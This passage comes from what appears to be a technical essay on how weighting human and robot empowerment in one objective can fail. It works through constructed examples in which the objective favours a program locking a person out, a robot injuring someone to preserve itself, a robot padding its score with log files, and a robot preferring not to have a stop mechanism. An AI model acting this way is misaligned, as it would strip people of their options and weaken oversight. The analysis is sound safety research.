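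A longer horizon is easier to defend than a number like 0.99, since a designer can ask how long the consequences of a decision last. But Salge and Polani say that the time needed to calculate empowerment rises dramatically with the horizon, and that the human term currently works best for immediate consequences. Their standard calculation also fixes the human's whole sequence of actions in advance, so it can't represent a person who responds to what the robot does along the way. Much of a robot's usefulness may come from that kind of interaction.

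The robot also has to forecast its own usefulness, and an error in its favour makes protecting itself look justified. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models, leading to a kind of wishful thinking. Such an error hardly matters for a scratch, because the lift robot is worth at least 0.5 bit-days unless the chance of a breakdown is below about one in 6,000 per day. Larger harms leave less room for error. Suppose the robot could save itself only by injuring someone, causing a loss of one bit for 50 days. At a 2 percent chance of a breakdown, the robot is worth 60 bit-days and the injury is justified. If the true chance is 1.6 percent, the robot is worth only 48 bit-days and the injury is not justified.

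## A walker on a grid and a board of switches: how actions and time add bits

The lift robot gained 100 bits when someone installed a hundred lights in its casing. It could gain as many without new equipment if it acted more often or computed its empowerment over a longer time horizon. How fast the bits accumulate depends on what counts as an outcome, and that choice can affect the human's protection more than the weights do.

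Every channel has two ceilings. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(A; S) equals H(A) − H(A|S) as well as H(S) − H(S|A), and it cannot exceed either H(A) or H(S). Entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Over a horizon of n steps, this gives

E ≤ n × log₂(number of actions)

E ≤ log₂(number of distinguishable outcomes)

The first ceiling grows linearly with the horizon, while the second grows only if extra steps bring new outcomes within reach. Empowerment cannot exceed either ceiling, so the lower one is the limit.

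### Endpoints and paths

Salge and colleagues illustrate empowerment with a walker on a grid that can step north, east, south or west, or stay where it is. Its sensor reports its position after the last step. On an open grid, the walker can use n steps to reach any cell within a walking distance of n, a total of 1 + 4 + 8 + … + 4n = 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. With five steps it can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. There are 3,125 sequences of five actions, but most are redundant, because stepping north then east ends in the same cell as stepping east then north.

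If the walker also has a record of its position after every step, each of the 3,125 sequences produces a different record, so its empowerment rises to the first ceiling, 5 log₂ 5 = 11.61 bits. The increase comes only from telling more routes apart, since the walker still can't go anywhere new.

| Steps | Cells within reach | Bits if the endpoint counts | Bits if the whole path counts |
|---|---|---|---|
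| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 | 11.61 |
| 10 | 221 | 7.79 | 23.22 |
| 50 | 5,101 | 12.32 | 116.10 |
| 100 | 20,201 | 14.30 | 232.19 |

Going from 50 steps to 100 adds about 2 bits to the endpoint figure and 116 to the path figure.

In *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) try a third count, aggregated empowerment, which includes every state the agent can pass through on the way. On the open grid this would give the same numbers as counting only endpoints, because a walker that arrives early can wait. The two counts differ when many action sequences end in the same state, such as death, because aggregated empowerment also includes the states the agent could reach beforehand.

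In a bounded world the endpoint figure levels off. Salge and colleagues show a maze of 100 cells in which five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 11 to 46 reachable cells. With a horizon of 100 steps, the walker can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere. If it could also sense all its past actions, its empowerment would be 232 bits everywhere, which is the first ceiling. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do everything has no reason to prefer one state to another.

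A robot term that is flat across all states in which the robot works cancels out when the robot stays on under every plan. If a person can switch the robot off, however, one plan leaves it with 232 bits and another with none. At an exchange rate of 99, that difference makes up for 2.3 lost human bits. With the endpoint figure of 6.64 bits, the difference would make up for only 0.07.

### The switch board

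Path counting also explains the switch board of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, which gives a human 9 bits of empowerment and no way to reach any goal. At each step the human can flip one of m switches or wait, so there are m + 1 distinguishable choices. Every sequence of choices leaves a different history of the board, and T steps give

E_H = T log₂(m + 1)

With seven switches and three steps, this is 3 log₂ 8 = 9 bits. If the robot assists instead, the switches freeze and the human can walk into any of four rooms, one for each possible goal, but can't leave. The human can enter a room at the first, second or third step, or stay outside, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

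The table gives the published values, plus a constructed column showing what the value would be if only the endpoint counted. "Goal revealed" is the information an observer would gain about which goal the human was pursuing.

| Robot's policy | Bits by path | Bits by endpoint | Goal revealed | Goals within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches respond, goals blocked | 9 | 6 | 0 bits | None |
| Goals respond, switches frozen | 3.70 | 2.32 | 2 bits | All four |

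Proposition 2 of their paper generalizes this. If there are more switches than goals, a robot that maximizes the human's empowerment prefers the board at every horizon, and the board's margin grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases. Over longer horizons, fewer switches are enough. With four goals, it takes five switches to beat assistance in a single step, but only two in three steps, where they give 4.75 bits. Over thirty steps, the original seven switches give 90 bits and assistance gives 6.92.

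Counting endpoints would shrink the problem, but the robot would still choose the board. Three steps can leave the board in 64 configurations, hence the 6 bits, and seven switches can never give more than 7 bits, however long the human plays with them.

In this example the human's term is inflated, but the same formula applies to a robot's switches. A robot that can flip one of seven switches at each step gains 3 bits for every step of its horizon, and one that can set all seven at once gains 7. In a weighted sum, these added bits can offset human losses. A useless board for the human can also hide those losses, since its 9 bits would offset 9 bits of real options taken away elsewhere.

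### When the robot can outbid everything the human has

As before, the weighted ranges decide whether the robot's gain can make up for the human's loss. When each term can run from zero to its ceiling, C_H for the human and C_R for the robot, the robot's full gain outweighs the human's total loss if

C_R / C_H > w_H / w_R

If the human and the robot have the same actions and both can attain the first ceiling, the ratio of their empowerments depends only on their horizons. At the game companion's rate of 2.5, the robot's term can outweigh the human's if its horizon is more than 2.5 times as long. If every sequence of actions had been distinguishable, a companion with a horizon of six instead of two could have gained 15.5 bits, contributing 3.10 to the weighted sum, compared with 2.58 for everything the player had.

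Counting endpoints changes this a lot. For two walkers on separate open grids, the next table gives the shortest robot horizon that makes up for the human losing all empowerment.

| Exchange rate | Human's horizon | Robot's horizon, counting paths | Robot's horizon, counting endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 2.5 | 50 | 126 | About 30,500 |
| 99 | 2 | 199 | About 10⁵⁵ |

If we count endpoints, the robot needs the human's number of cells raised to the power of the exchange rate, which is more than a walker can reach. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 therefore protect the human almost completely when we count endpoints, but hardly at all under the other count. A designer who considered only the weights would miss this difference, unless the design also divided each term by its ceiling.

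The condition applies to a human who starts at the ceiling. A person with only one bit left can lose it in exchange for 99 robot bits, which a walker gets in 43 steps if paths count, or in about 560 trillion if only endpoints count. On the other hand, a robot usually keeps some empowerment under either plan, so it has less to gain than its ceiling suggests.

### Forty-one tokens

Software can add bits much faster than a walker. In a constructed example, a program works alongside a person, whom the designers model as having five possible actions at each of three steps. The person therefore has at most 3 log₂ 5 = 6.97 bits. The program writes text in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models output. Its vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, so each one can carry 17 bits. The weights are again 0.99 and 0.01.

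If the person loses all their empowerment, the weighted sum falls by 0.99 × 6.97 = 6.90. Each token the program can write adds at most 0.01 × 17 = 0.17, so 40 tokens add at most 6.80 and 41 add at most 6.97. A plan that takes every option away from the person can therefore increase the weighted sum if it lets the program write 41 more tokens, which is a sentence or two of English.

More lopsided weights help only in proportion to the exchange rate. The program needs 410 tokens at a rate of 999 and about 410,000, the length of a few novels, at a rate of a million.

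However, different tokens add bits only if they lead the program to sense different things afterwards. If it senses only whether a piece of code has passed a test, all its tokens together are worth at most one bit, or 0.01 in the sum. But language models take their own earlier output as input, so every sequence leads to a different reading, as it does for the walker that can sense all its past actions. The bits count even if nobody else reads the text. The text doesn't have to make sense either, because empowerment is a maximum over everything the program could write, and almost all of that is gibberish.

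### Ten bits per second

The person in this example has implausibly little influence. A more realistic model could use the estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. One of the paper's examples is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or ten keystrokes per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. In an interview with The Transmitter, the same rate is given as a count of options, with about 1,000 different strings of letters that the typist could produce in the next second.

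At that rate, 6.97 bits is about 0.7 seconds of behaviour. An hour comes to 36,000 bits, and at an exchange rate of 99 the program would need about 210,000 tokens to offset it. At 100 tokens per second, writing them would take about 35 minutes. The program would then produce 1,700 bits per second, which is 170 times the person's 10. Since 170 is more than 99, the program's bits would outweigh the person's over equal periods.

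A different estimate for the person would reverse this result. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects, with 39 for speech. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) also cites 39 for speech at the level of sounds, but about 13 at the level of words. If the person has 39 bits per second, the program's advantage drops from 170 to 44, which is below the exchange rate. Zheng and Meister want to explain why the senses take in about 100 million times as much information as behaviour puts out, and compared with that number "a ten-fold discrepancy is nothing dramatic". But even a fourfold discrepancy changes the outcome for a designer who has picked an exchange rate of 99.

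The comparison is also unfair to the person, because the two numbers measure different things. Zheng and Meister count only distinctions that matter to the task. They warn that taking the logarithm of the number of keys would greatly overestimate what a typist conveys, and 17 bits per token is the same kind of estimate. If the program writes ordinary English, with four characters per token and one bit per character, it produces 400 bits per second. That is only 40 times the person's rate, and the program would have to write three streams of text at once to outweigh the person.

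Some neuroscientists think that 10 bits per second is too low. Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he accepted the figure for conscious tasks. He and Pruszynski later published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) interprets the 10 bits as the rate at which people form and select the distinctions that change a task's outcome, and allows that much of the complexity of behaviour may lie in the body, in lower-level control and in feedback.

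For empowerment, the disagreement is partly about which movements to treat as actions. People don't choose the reflexes that restore their balance, so these reflexes add no options directly, but they make walking more reliable, and reliable actions carry more bits. A designer could instead treat every controllable twitch of every muscle as an action. A person's senses would hardly limit the result, since the cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 gigabits per second. The human term would become much larger, but I expect most of the new bits would be worth about as much to the person as the seven switches.

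The human rate, whatever it is, will be hard to raise. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* discusses a half-joking suggestion by Zheng and Meister that a person typing through a brain implant with a huge number of channels might communicate about as fast as someone on the phone. But a program can double its rate by running on twice as many processors. An exchange rate that protects people today may therefore stop protecting them after a hardware upgrade, even if nobody changes the weights.

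### Counting time twice

The horizon brings time into the channel itself. Time enters again when a robot that plans ahead adds up its scores over future steps. Designers usually multiply each later score by a further discount factor γ, a number slightly below one, so that a constant E at every step adds up to

E + γE + γ²E + … = E / (1 − γ)

A discount factor of 0.9 makes a lasting bit worth 10 times a bit held for one step, and a factor of 0.999 makes it worth 1,000 times as much. If the human's term has the discount factor γ_H and the robot's has γ_R, the exchange rate for lasting changes is

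(w_H / w_R) × (1 − γ_R) / (1 − γ_H)

With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, a γ_H of 0.9 and a γ_R of 0.999, the exchange rate is 99 × 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.99. The robot now needs slightly less than one bit to make up for a human bit, so the weights no longer give the protection they seemed to offer. A designer could choose these discount factors for sensible reasons. People are hard to predict, which is a reason to discount forecasts about them heavily, while a robot may be able to forecast the state of its own hardware far ahead.

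The two effects of time multiply. Suppose the human and the robot have the same actions, paths count, and the horizons are 3 steps for the human and 30 for the robot. The robot's ceiling is then 10 times the human's, and with the discount factors above, its discounted total can be 1,000 times the human's. Part of this difference is double counting. A 30-step window that starts now shares 29 steps with the window that starts one step later, so the total counts the same future action up to 30 times for the robot but only up to 3 times for the human.

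Using one discount factor for both terms removes the mismatch for lasting changes, but it still gives earlier bits more weight. If γ is 0.99 and the human's loss comes 300 steps after the robot's gain, the loss counts for about 5 percent of its size, and the exchange rate falls from 99 to 4.9.

Adding up scores over time also makes the switch board more attractive. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues score only the current state, but note that a total over all the states a robot's policy leads to could differ. In their example, a human who goes straight to their goal has 3.70 bits at the start and none afterwards, because the rooms have no exit. The board provides 9 bits at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 3.70 bits for assistance and 90 for the board.

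### What slows the growth

Real agents rarely attain the first ceiling. On the switch board, the human has 12 actions, including four for entering the rooms and one for waiting. Three steps could give up to 10.75 bits, but when the goals are blocked, trying to enter a room has the same effect as waiting, which leaves only 9 bits. On the grid, the order of the steps doesn't affect the endpoint, so many sequences end at the same place, which reduces 116 bits to 12.

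Noise also reduces empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 one-step situations in which each of eight actions led to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Empowerment could be at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, but it averaged 0.585 bits, about a quarter of that.

Noise of this kind lowers the path figure, but the figure still grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose each of the walker's actions has its intended effect nine times in ten and otherwise has the effect of one of the other four actions, chosen at random. Each step then adds 1.65 bits instead of 2.32, and 50 steps add 83 bits instead of 116.

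Noise has a larger effect on endpoints. If a random gust can push the walker at every step, uncertainty about its final position grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, n. The number of endpoints it can reliably choose between then grows in proportion to n instead of n², so doubling a long horizon adds about one bit instead of two. A walker that can see its position and correct its course would recover most of the loss. Salge and colleagues mention an example in which such feedback increases empowerment.

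Limited computing power can put an unintended cap on measured empowerment. The 2018 paper on tree search describes an earlier simulation in which an agent chose among 12 actions at each of 15 steps. That allows about 15 quadrillion sequences, so the agent's empowerment could be at most 53.8 bits. The researchers evaluated only a random sample of the sequences. A sample of a thousand can lead to at most a thousand outcomes, so the estimate could never exceed 10 bits however powerful the agent was. Random sampling also tended to miss places that only a few exact sequences reach, such as the far side of a bridge. Tree search finds more of them with the same amount of computation. A better algorithm or a faster computer can therefore raise a robot's measured empowerment, and with it the number of human bits the robot can outweigh in the sum, without changing what the robot can do.

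Coarse sensors are the most dependable of these limits, because they lower the second ceiling, which extra steps cannot overcome. They are also easy to undo. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the walker can push. The walker's empowerment is the same everywhere if it cannot sense the box, but higher near the box if it can, even though its actions change the world in the same way in both cases. In another experiment they review, an evolutionary algorithm chose an agent's sensors to maximize its empowerment, with a small penalty for each sensor to keep the number down.

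A robot that maximizes a weighted sum has a similar incentive to improve its own sensors, and the simplest improvement may be a log file. If the robot records each action and can read the file at the end, its final reading contains the whole path, so a formula that counts only endpoints gives the same figure as one that counts paths. One gigabyte holds 8 billion bits. At an exchange rate of 99, a full log of that size would offset the loss of about 81 million human bits, or three months of a person's behaviour at 10 bits per second.

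## Dividing one resource between a human and a robot

A robot that fills a log file gains bits of empowerment without taking any from anyone else. The weights matter only when a plan gives the robot more bits and the human fewer, which often happens because both could control the same thing. Salge and Polani describe control of a shared variable as a limited resource, because if one agent controls it fully, the other has no control. In their simulation of a robot that stops near people, within a ring around the person, that person's steps decide whether the robot can move. The person has more influence on the robot's position in that ring, and the robot's own empowerment begins to drop there.

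### A door with one bit

In a constructed example, a door is either open or shut, and both the human and the robot can see it. Each has a control panel, but only one panel works at a time, and the robot decides which. Whoever has the working panel has 1 bit of empowerment, and the other has none. With weights of 0.99 for the human and 0.01 for the robot, the weighted sum is 0.99 if the human's panel works and 0.01 if the robot's does, so a robot that maximizes the sum chooses the human's panel.

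Taking turns doesn't improve the sum. If the human's panel works on a fraction t of days, and both know which days, the average is

0.99t + 0.01(1 − t) = 0.01 + 0.98t

which is highest when t is 1. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give the human the door every day too. When both sides would get the same number of bits from a resource, even a slightly larger weight takes all of it.

The limit is looser if both can work the door at once. Suppose each has a switch, like the two switches for a staircase light, and flipping either one changes the door. If the robot never touches its switch, the human has 1 bit. The robot also has 1 bit if it can predict the human, because empowerment measures what an agent could do. The sum is then 1.00, which counts one door twice. If the robot flips its switch at random, the human has zero bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' formula includes this dependence by averaging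 over the robot's actions when calculating the human's channel. The robot's switch reduces the human's empowerment only if the robot uses it unpredictably.

### Two senders on one channel

Information theorists count more strictly, by measuring how much two senders can transmit at the same time. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, by Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, applies this approach to agents that share an environment, treating both agents' actions as inputs to one channel whose output is the next state of the world. For the door with two switches, the two agents' transmission rates can add up to at most 1 bit.

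*Network information theory for classical-quantum channels* (2012) illustrates the trade-off between senders with an "adder channel", which behaves like a display that shows how many of two buttons are down: 0, 1 or 2. Two agents who press independently can transmit 1.5 bits together, though neither can transmit more than 1 bit.

According to *On the Capacity Region of Additive-Multiplicative MAC with Heterogeneous Input Constraints* (2026), a weighted sum of the two rates is again largest at an extreme division, a corner of the set of possible rates, when the weights differ. The sender with the larger weight gets its full rate and the other gets what is left. On the adder channel, the human would get 1 bit and the robot half a bit, whether the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.51 and 0.49. With more than two senders, *Achieving Capacity Region of 2-users Weak GIC by Enlarging the Core* (2021)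 also assigns higher rates to larger weights.

The human gets the full bit only if whoever reads the display knows which button the robot pressed. Otherwise, a display of 1 is ambiguous, and the human's rate falls to half a bit. Capdepuy and colleagues point out that agents acting at the same moment usually can't know each other's actions unless they share some earlier information.

A robot could supply that information by announcing its plans. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot with their goal-based objective to make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. They expect no such commitments from a robot that maximizes channel capacity, since capacity does not depend on what the human believes. Such a robot would still have a reason to act predictably, but it would assume in its calculation that the human already makes the best use of that predictability.

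A robot can reduce a human's empowerment by adding noise, even without taking over a shared control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* models each agent's actions as a signal to its own sensors and as interference at every other agent's. For a single channel with Gaussian noise, the capacity in bits is ½ log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power). If the human's signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, the human has 2 bits of empowerment. If the robot's movements then add interference 4 times as strong as the original noise, the ratio drops from 15 to 3, and the human has 1 bit.

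One of the paper's experiments uses two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each pendulum has a motor at its hinge and senses only its own angle. When each maximized its own empowerment and one motor was much stronger, the stronger pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. Pendulums of similar strength could both get upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum did.

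Whether agents compete can depend on small details. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents on a line of tiles, where they could step left, step right or stay put but couldn't share a tile. With two tiles between them, the agents could transmit 3.17 bits in total, and neither affected the other's rate. The total fell to 2.92 bits with one tile between them and 2.5 bits when they were side by side. Without the option of staying put, the total was 2 bits at every distance and the agents no longer interfered with each other's rates, although they could still collide.

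### A building with a thousand rooms

Many resources come in amounts, so a robot can give the human some and keep the rest. In a constructed example, a robot assigns the M rooms of a building, and the human and the robot can each enter only their own rooms. Both can be in one room at a time, so the number of outcomes open to each is the number of rooms they have. If the human gets m_H rooms and the robot m_R, the weighted sum is

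w_H log₂ m_H + w_R log₂ m_R, with m_H + m_R = M

At the best division, moving a little more of the resource in either direction must leave the sum unchanged. An extra room adds about 1/(m ln 2) bits to a side that has m rooms, so the condition is

w_H / m_H = w_R / m_R

The rooms are therefore divided in the same ratio as the weights. If the weights add up to 1, each side's share equals its weight, so a robot with a weight of 0.01 gets 1 percent of the building, or 10 rooms out of 1,000 and 10,000 out of a million. In a building with fewer than about 270 rooms, the robot's weighted gain from 1 percent of the rooms is smaller than the human's weighted loss, so the human gets them all. Giving up 1 percent of the rooms reduces the human's empowerment by 0.0145 bits, whatever the size of the building.

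This division doesn't depend on how many options each room offers. If the robot could stand in 100 distinguishable places in every room, its term would rise by log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, but the increase would be the same for every division that gives it at least one room. In a large building, its share would still be about 1 percent.

Copies of the robot do change the division. Suppose there are k robots, the weight applies to their joint empowerment, and each can be in any of the robots' rooms independently. They then have m_R^k outcomes, or k log₂ m_R bits, and their share becomes

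k w_R / (w_H + k w_R)

| Number of robots | Robots' share at weights of 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.2% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

The result is different again if bits grow in proportion to the number of rooms. Suppose that the human and the robot control the lights in their rooms and have time to set every one. Each light they can switch independently adds 1 bit. With b_H lights per room for the human and b_R for the robot, the weighted sum is

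w_H b_H m_H + w_R b_R (M − m_H)

Each room that moves from the robot to the human changes the weighted sum by w_H b_H − w_R b_R, where w is each side's weight and b is its bits of empowerment per room. This change is the same however many rooms the human already has, so the sum is largest when the whole building goes to the side with the larger product of weight and bits per room.

If the human has a weight of 0.99 and can switch one light per room, and the robot has a weight of 0.01 and can switch 100, each room adds 0.99 to the weighted sum when given to the human and 1.00 when given to the robot. With 1,000 rooms, giving everything to the human produces a sum of 990, and giving everything to the robot produces 1,000, so maximizing the sum gives the robot every room. If the robot could switch only 98 lights per room, it would get none. A designer who misjudged the number of lights by a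 few percent could therefore assign every room to the wrong party.

### One choice or many independent ones

Whether logarithmic or linear growth is more realistic depends on how an agent can use the resource. Heitzig and Potham's measure is logarithmic in the number of options for a single choice, but the bits from separate, non-interacting situations add up. For example, more money for one holiday gives a traveller more destinations to choose from, but the traveller still picks only one. Heitzig and Potham suggest that power could plausibly be linear in money if the money pays others to make independent choices in one's favour. They were discussing how to divide a resource between two people, where their objective generally favours an equal split.

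The same distinction applies when engineers add power to a transmitter. By the formula for a noisy channel, multiplying the signal power by 17, from 15 to 255 times the noise, raises capacity from 2 bits to 4. Seventeen separate channels, each with the original power, would carry 34 bits in total.

An agent that maximizes bits will look for the second kind of use. Suppose 100 units of some material can make either one dial with 100 settings or 50 switches with two settings each. The dial gives 6.64 bits and the switches give 50. With 10,000 units, the dial gives 13.3 bits and the switches give 5,000.

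People can hire helpers and buy switches too, but doing so adds less to their empowerment when it is measured by channel capacity. By that measure, a helper's choice adds to the employer's empowerment only to the extent that the employer's actions determine it. A person who conveys 10 bits per second would need 100 seconds to give a thousand helpers one bit of instruction each, while a program that writes 1,700 bits per second would need 0.6 seconds. Helpers who decide well on their own may be very useful to the person. Channel capacity leaves out that benefit, but Heitzig and Potham's measure can include it.

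The human's bits may therefore grow with the logarithm of a resource while the robot's grow in proportion to it. In the building, the human would still be in one room at a time, and the robot would control one light in each of its rooms. The sum is now w_H log₂ m_H + w_R m_R, and the best division satisfies

w_H / (m_H ln 2) = w_R, so m_H = (w_H / w_R) / ln 2

With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the human gets 143 rooms in any building that has at least that many, regardless of its total M. In a building with 100 rooms, the human gets them all. With 1,000 rooms, the robot gets 857, and with a million it gets all but 143. Those 143 rooms give the human 7.2 bits of empowerment, compared with 19.9 bits for the whole million. For the human to get half of the million rooms, the exchange rate would have to be about 350,000, and keeping the human's share at half would require doubling that rate whenever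 the building doubled in size.

This mixed case seems the most realistic of the three for software, because a program can run in many copies, while a person has only one body. The reassuring result that a weight of 0.01 gives a share of 1 percent depends on the robot being as bad as the human at using many things at once.

### When obedience costs the robot nothing

Some plans raise both terms, or raise one without lowering the other. Salge and Polani argue that a robot which reacts reliably to a person amplifies the person's actions. In one of their simulations, the robot mirrors the person's movements whenever it can see them. The person's influence on the robot is greatest where the robot can see the person but stays outside the shutdown distance.

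In a constructed example, a robot can carry out any of four tasks, and a person can give any of four commands and see what the robot does. If the robot always obeys, the person has 2 bits of empowerment. If it gets one command in ten wrong and does one of the other tasks at random, the person has 1.37 bits, and if it ignores the commands and picks tasks at random, the person has zero. The robot has 2 bits in every case, because it could carry out any of the four tasks whether or not it obeys. Obeying therefore doesn't reduce the robot's term in the weighted sum, so any positive weight on the person's term is enough to produce obedience.

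A mechanism that physically stops the robot reduces the robot's empowerment. A robot whose objective includes a term for its own empowerment therefore has a reason to prefer stopping on request to having a stop mechanism, even if people would trust the mechanism more.

Coordination can also increase two agents' combined capacity to control a shared variable. In one channel that Capdepuy and colleagues study, two agents each choose 0 or 1. If they agree, the output is the value they chose, and if they disagree, the output is random. In the door example, the human and the robot vote on whether the door should open. The human's empowerment is 0.19 bits if the robot votes at random, 0.32 bits if it always votes the same way, and 1 bit if it sees the human's vote and copies it. Their combined capacity is 0.5 bits when they vote independently and 1 bit when they coordinate. In a numerical search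 over small channels, Capdepuy and colleagues found none in which coordination more than doubled the total.

A robot can react reliably without being useful. Salge and Polani note that the calculation depends only on how consistently the robot responds, not on how precisely its actions match the human's. A robot that always fetched tea when someone asked for coffee, and coffee when they asked for tea, would give them the same number of bits as one that got both right. Similarly, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that rewiring an interface so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome doesn't change how much information a person's behaviour reveals about their goal.

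The linked pendulums are a physical example of one agent widening another's channel. When each pendulum maximized its own empowerment, neither got upright with a torque below about 0.5. In a second set of runs, the right pendulum maximized the left one's empowerment while the left still maximized its own. The left pendulum then got upright over a much larger range of motor strengths, and the range grew further when the right pendulum was stronger.

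More capable assistants may also have less need to take from others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* compares simulated assistants that maximized a user's empowerment in small grids of movable boxes. An assistant that could push and pull only the boxes next to it reduced a bystander's empowerment in 56 percent of layouts. One that could move any box reduced it in 31 percent. The paper's hypothesis is that the second assistant had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

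Giving the second assistant the power to freeze the bystander for three steps left the figure little changed at 27 percent. For an assistant that instead tried to infer and serve the user's goal, the same power raised the figure from 58 to 96 percent. The suggested reason is that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removed. A robot could raise its own empowerment in the same way, since an unpredictable human lowers it. The robot could regain the lost bits of empowerment without harming anyone by learning to predict the human, but it could also regain them by locking the human in a room.

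## Putting the two terms on a common scale

To normalize the weighted sum, a designer first divides each term by a scale of its own, D_H for the human and D_R for the robot, and then applies the weights:

w_H E_H / D_H + w_R E_R / D_R

One human bit now changes the sum by w_H/D_H and one robot bit by w_R/D_R, so the exchange rate becomes

(w_H / w_R) × (D_R / D_H)

The weights are left to express the value judgement alone. The hard part is choosing what to divide by.

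### One decision on four scales

This constructed example uses the same person, who has five possible actions at each of three steps, and the same program, which writes tokens worth up to 17 bits each. This time the program can write at most 100 tokens, so the ceilings are 6.97 bits for the person and 1,700 bits for the program. The weights are 0.9 for the person and 0.1 for the program. At present the person has 6 bits and the program may write 10 tokens. The program has three plans to choose from.

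| Plan | Person's bits | Program's tokens | Program's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6 | 10 | 170 |
| Expand | 5.5 | 80 | 1,360 |
| Lock out | 0 | 100 | 1,700 |

Moving from Stay to Expand takes half a bit from the person and gives the program 1,190, so it raises the sum when the exchange rate is below 2,380. Moving from Expand to Lock out takes another 5.5 bits from the person and gives the program another 340, which raises the sum only when the rate is below about 62. The program therefore stays at rates above 2,380, expands at rates between about 62 and 2,380, and locks the person out at lower rates.

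Four denominators are obvious candidates:

- the ceiling, D = number of steps × log₂(number of actions);
- the range, D = highest value − lowest value among the available plans;
- the starting value, D = the term's value before the decision;
- the standard deviation, D = √(average of (E − mean)²) over the available plans.

Designers often subtract the lowest value or the mean before dividing. The subtraction shifts every plan's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which plan is chosen. The last two columns show what happens if Lock out isn't available.

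| Denominator | D_H | D_R | Exchange rate | Choice | Rate without Lock out | Choice without Lock out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 9 | Lock out | 9 | Expand |
| Ceiling | 6.97 | 1,700 | About 2,200 | Expand | About 2,200 | Expand |
| Range | 6 | 1,530 | 2,295 | Expand | 21,420 | Stay |
| Starting value | 6 | 170 | 255 | Expand | 255 | Expand |
| Standard deviation | 2.72 | 656 | About 2,170 | Expand | 21,420 | Stay |

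All four methods prevent the lockout that the raw weights would have produced. They disagree about almost everything else.

### What the ceiling buys

When each term is divided by its ceiling, one human bit counts for as much as about 2,200 robot bits, up from 9. More importantly, the robot's term can now add at most 0.1 to the sum, however many tokens that takes, while a person at the ceiling contributes 0.9. As long as the human term has the larger weight, raising the robot's empowerment from zero to its ceiling can't make up for the person's falling from its ceiling to zero.

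The program's gain can still offset part of the human's loss. Its full gain of 0.1 offsets a human loss of x bits when 0.9x/6.97 = 0.1, which gives x = 0.77, one ninth of the human's ceiling. A person who loses 0.77 bits loses 42 percent of their options. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the corresponding loss is 0.07 bits, or about 5 percent of their options.

The guarantee is awkward because it is a fraction of the ceiling in bits. If the designers had modelled an hour of the person's behaviour at 10 bits per second, the ceiling would be 36,000 bits, and one ninth of that would let the program halve the person's options 4,000 times. The guarantee also allows someone with less than 0.77 bits to lose everything. The person with two buttons and two unreliable lamps has only 0.53 bits, so the guarantee does not protect them from a program that gains its full 1,700 bits.

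A ceiling can also be much higher than anything a person could attain. If noise limits anyone in this person's position to 1.5 bits, then 0.77 bits is about half of the attainable maximum. The ceiling also depends on how the designers list the actions. Suppose they count each of the person's five actions twice, once for each hand, although the choice of hand doesn't affect the result. The person's empowerment stays the same, but the ceiling rises to 3 log₂ 10 = 9.97 bits and the exchange rate falls to about 1,500.

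Still, the ceiling is the only one of the four denominators that depends on neither the current situation nor the list of plans. It also deals with a problem that faster hardware causes for raw bits. If the program's limit rises to 200 tokens and the designers update its ceiling, the exchange rate doubles, so the most human empowerment that the program's gains can offset remains 0.77 bits.

### Plans that nobody chooses

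With range scaling, the program stays when it has two plans and expands when it has three, even though it doesn't choose the third. Adding the third plan, Lock out, widens the human's range from 0.5 bits to 6, so the half-bit loss from expanding goes from being the whole range to a twelfth of it. Adding a much worse plan therefore reduces the weight given to a moderate loss.

When there are only two plans, one better for the person and the other better for the program, the size of the difference in bits doesn't affect the choice. Each normalized term is 1 under one plan and 0 under the other, so the program chooses the plan that favours the term with the larger weight. Suppose the person's term has the larger weight, and one plan would lose the person a thousandth of a bit and gain the program 1,530. The exchange rate is then 13.8 million, and the program turns the gain down. Salge and Polani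 doubted a strict order because of the same oversensitivity.

Rescaling by the range can also protect the person less than the raw weights did. If the program's plans differ by only 1 bit while the human's differ by 6, the exchange rate is 9 × 1/6 = 1.5. One extra switch for the program would make up for a loss of 0.67 human bits, or 37 percent of the person's options. A designer could avoid these swings by fixing the range once, over every plan the program might ever have, but this amounts to another way of estimating the ceiling.

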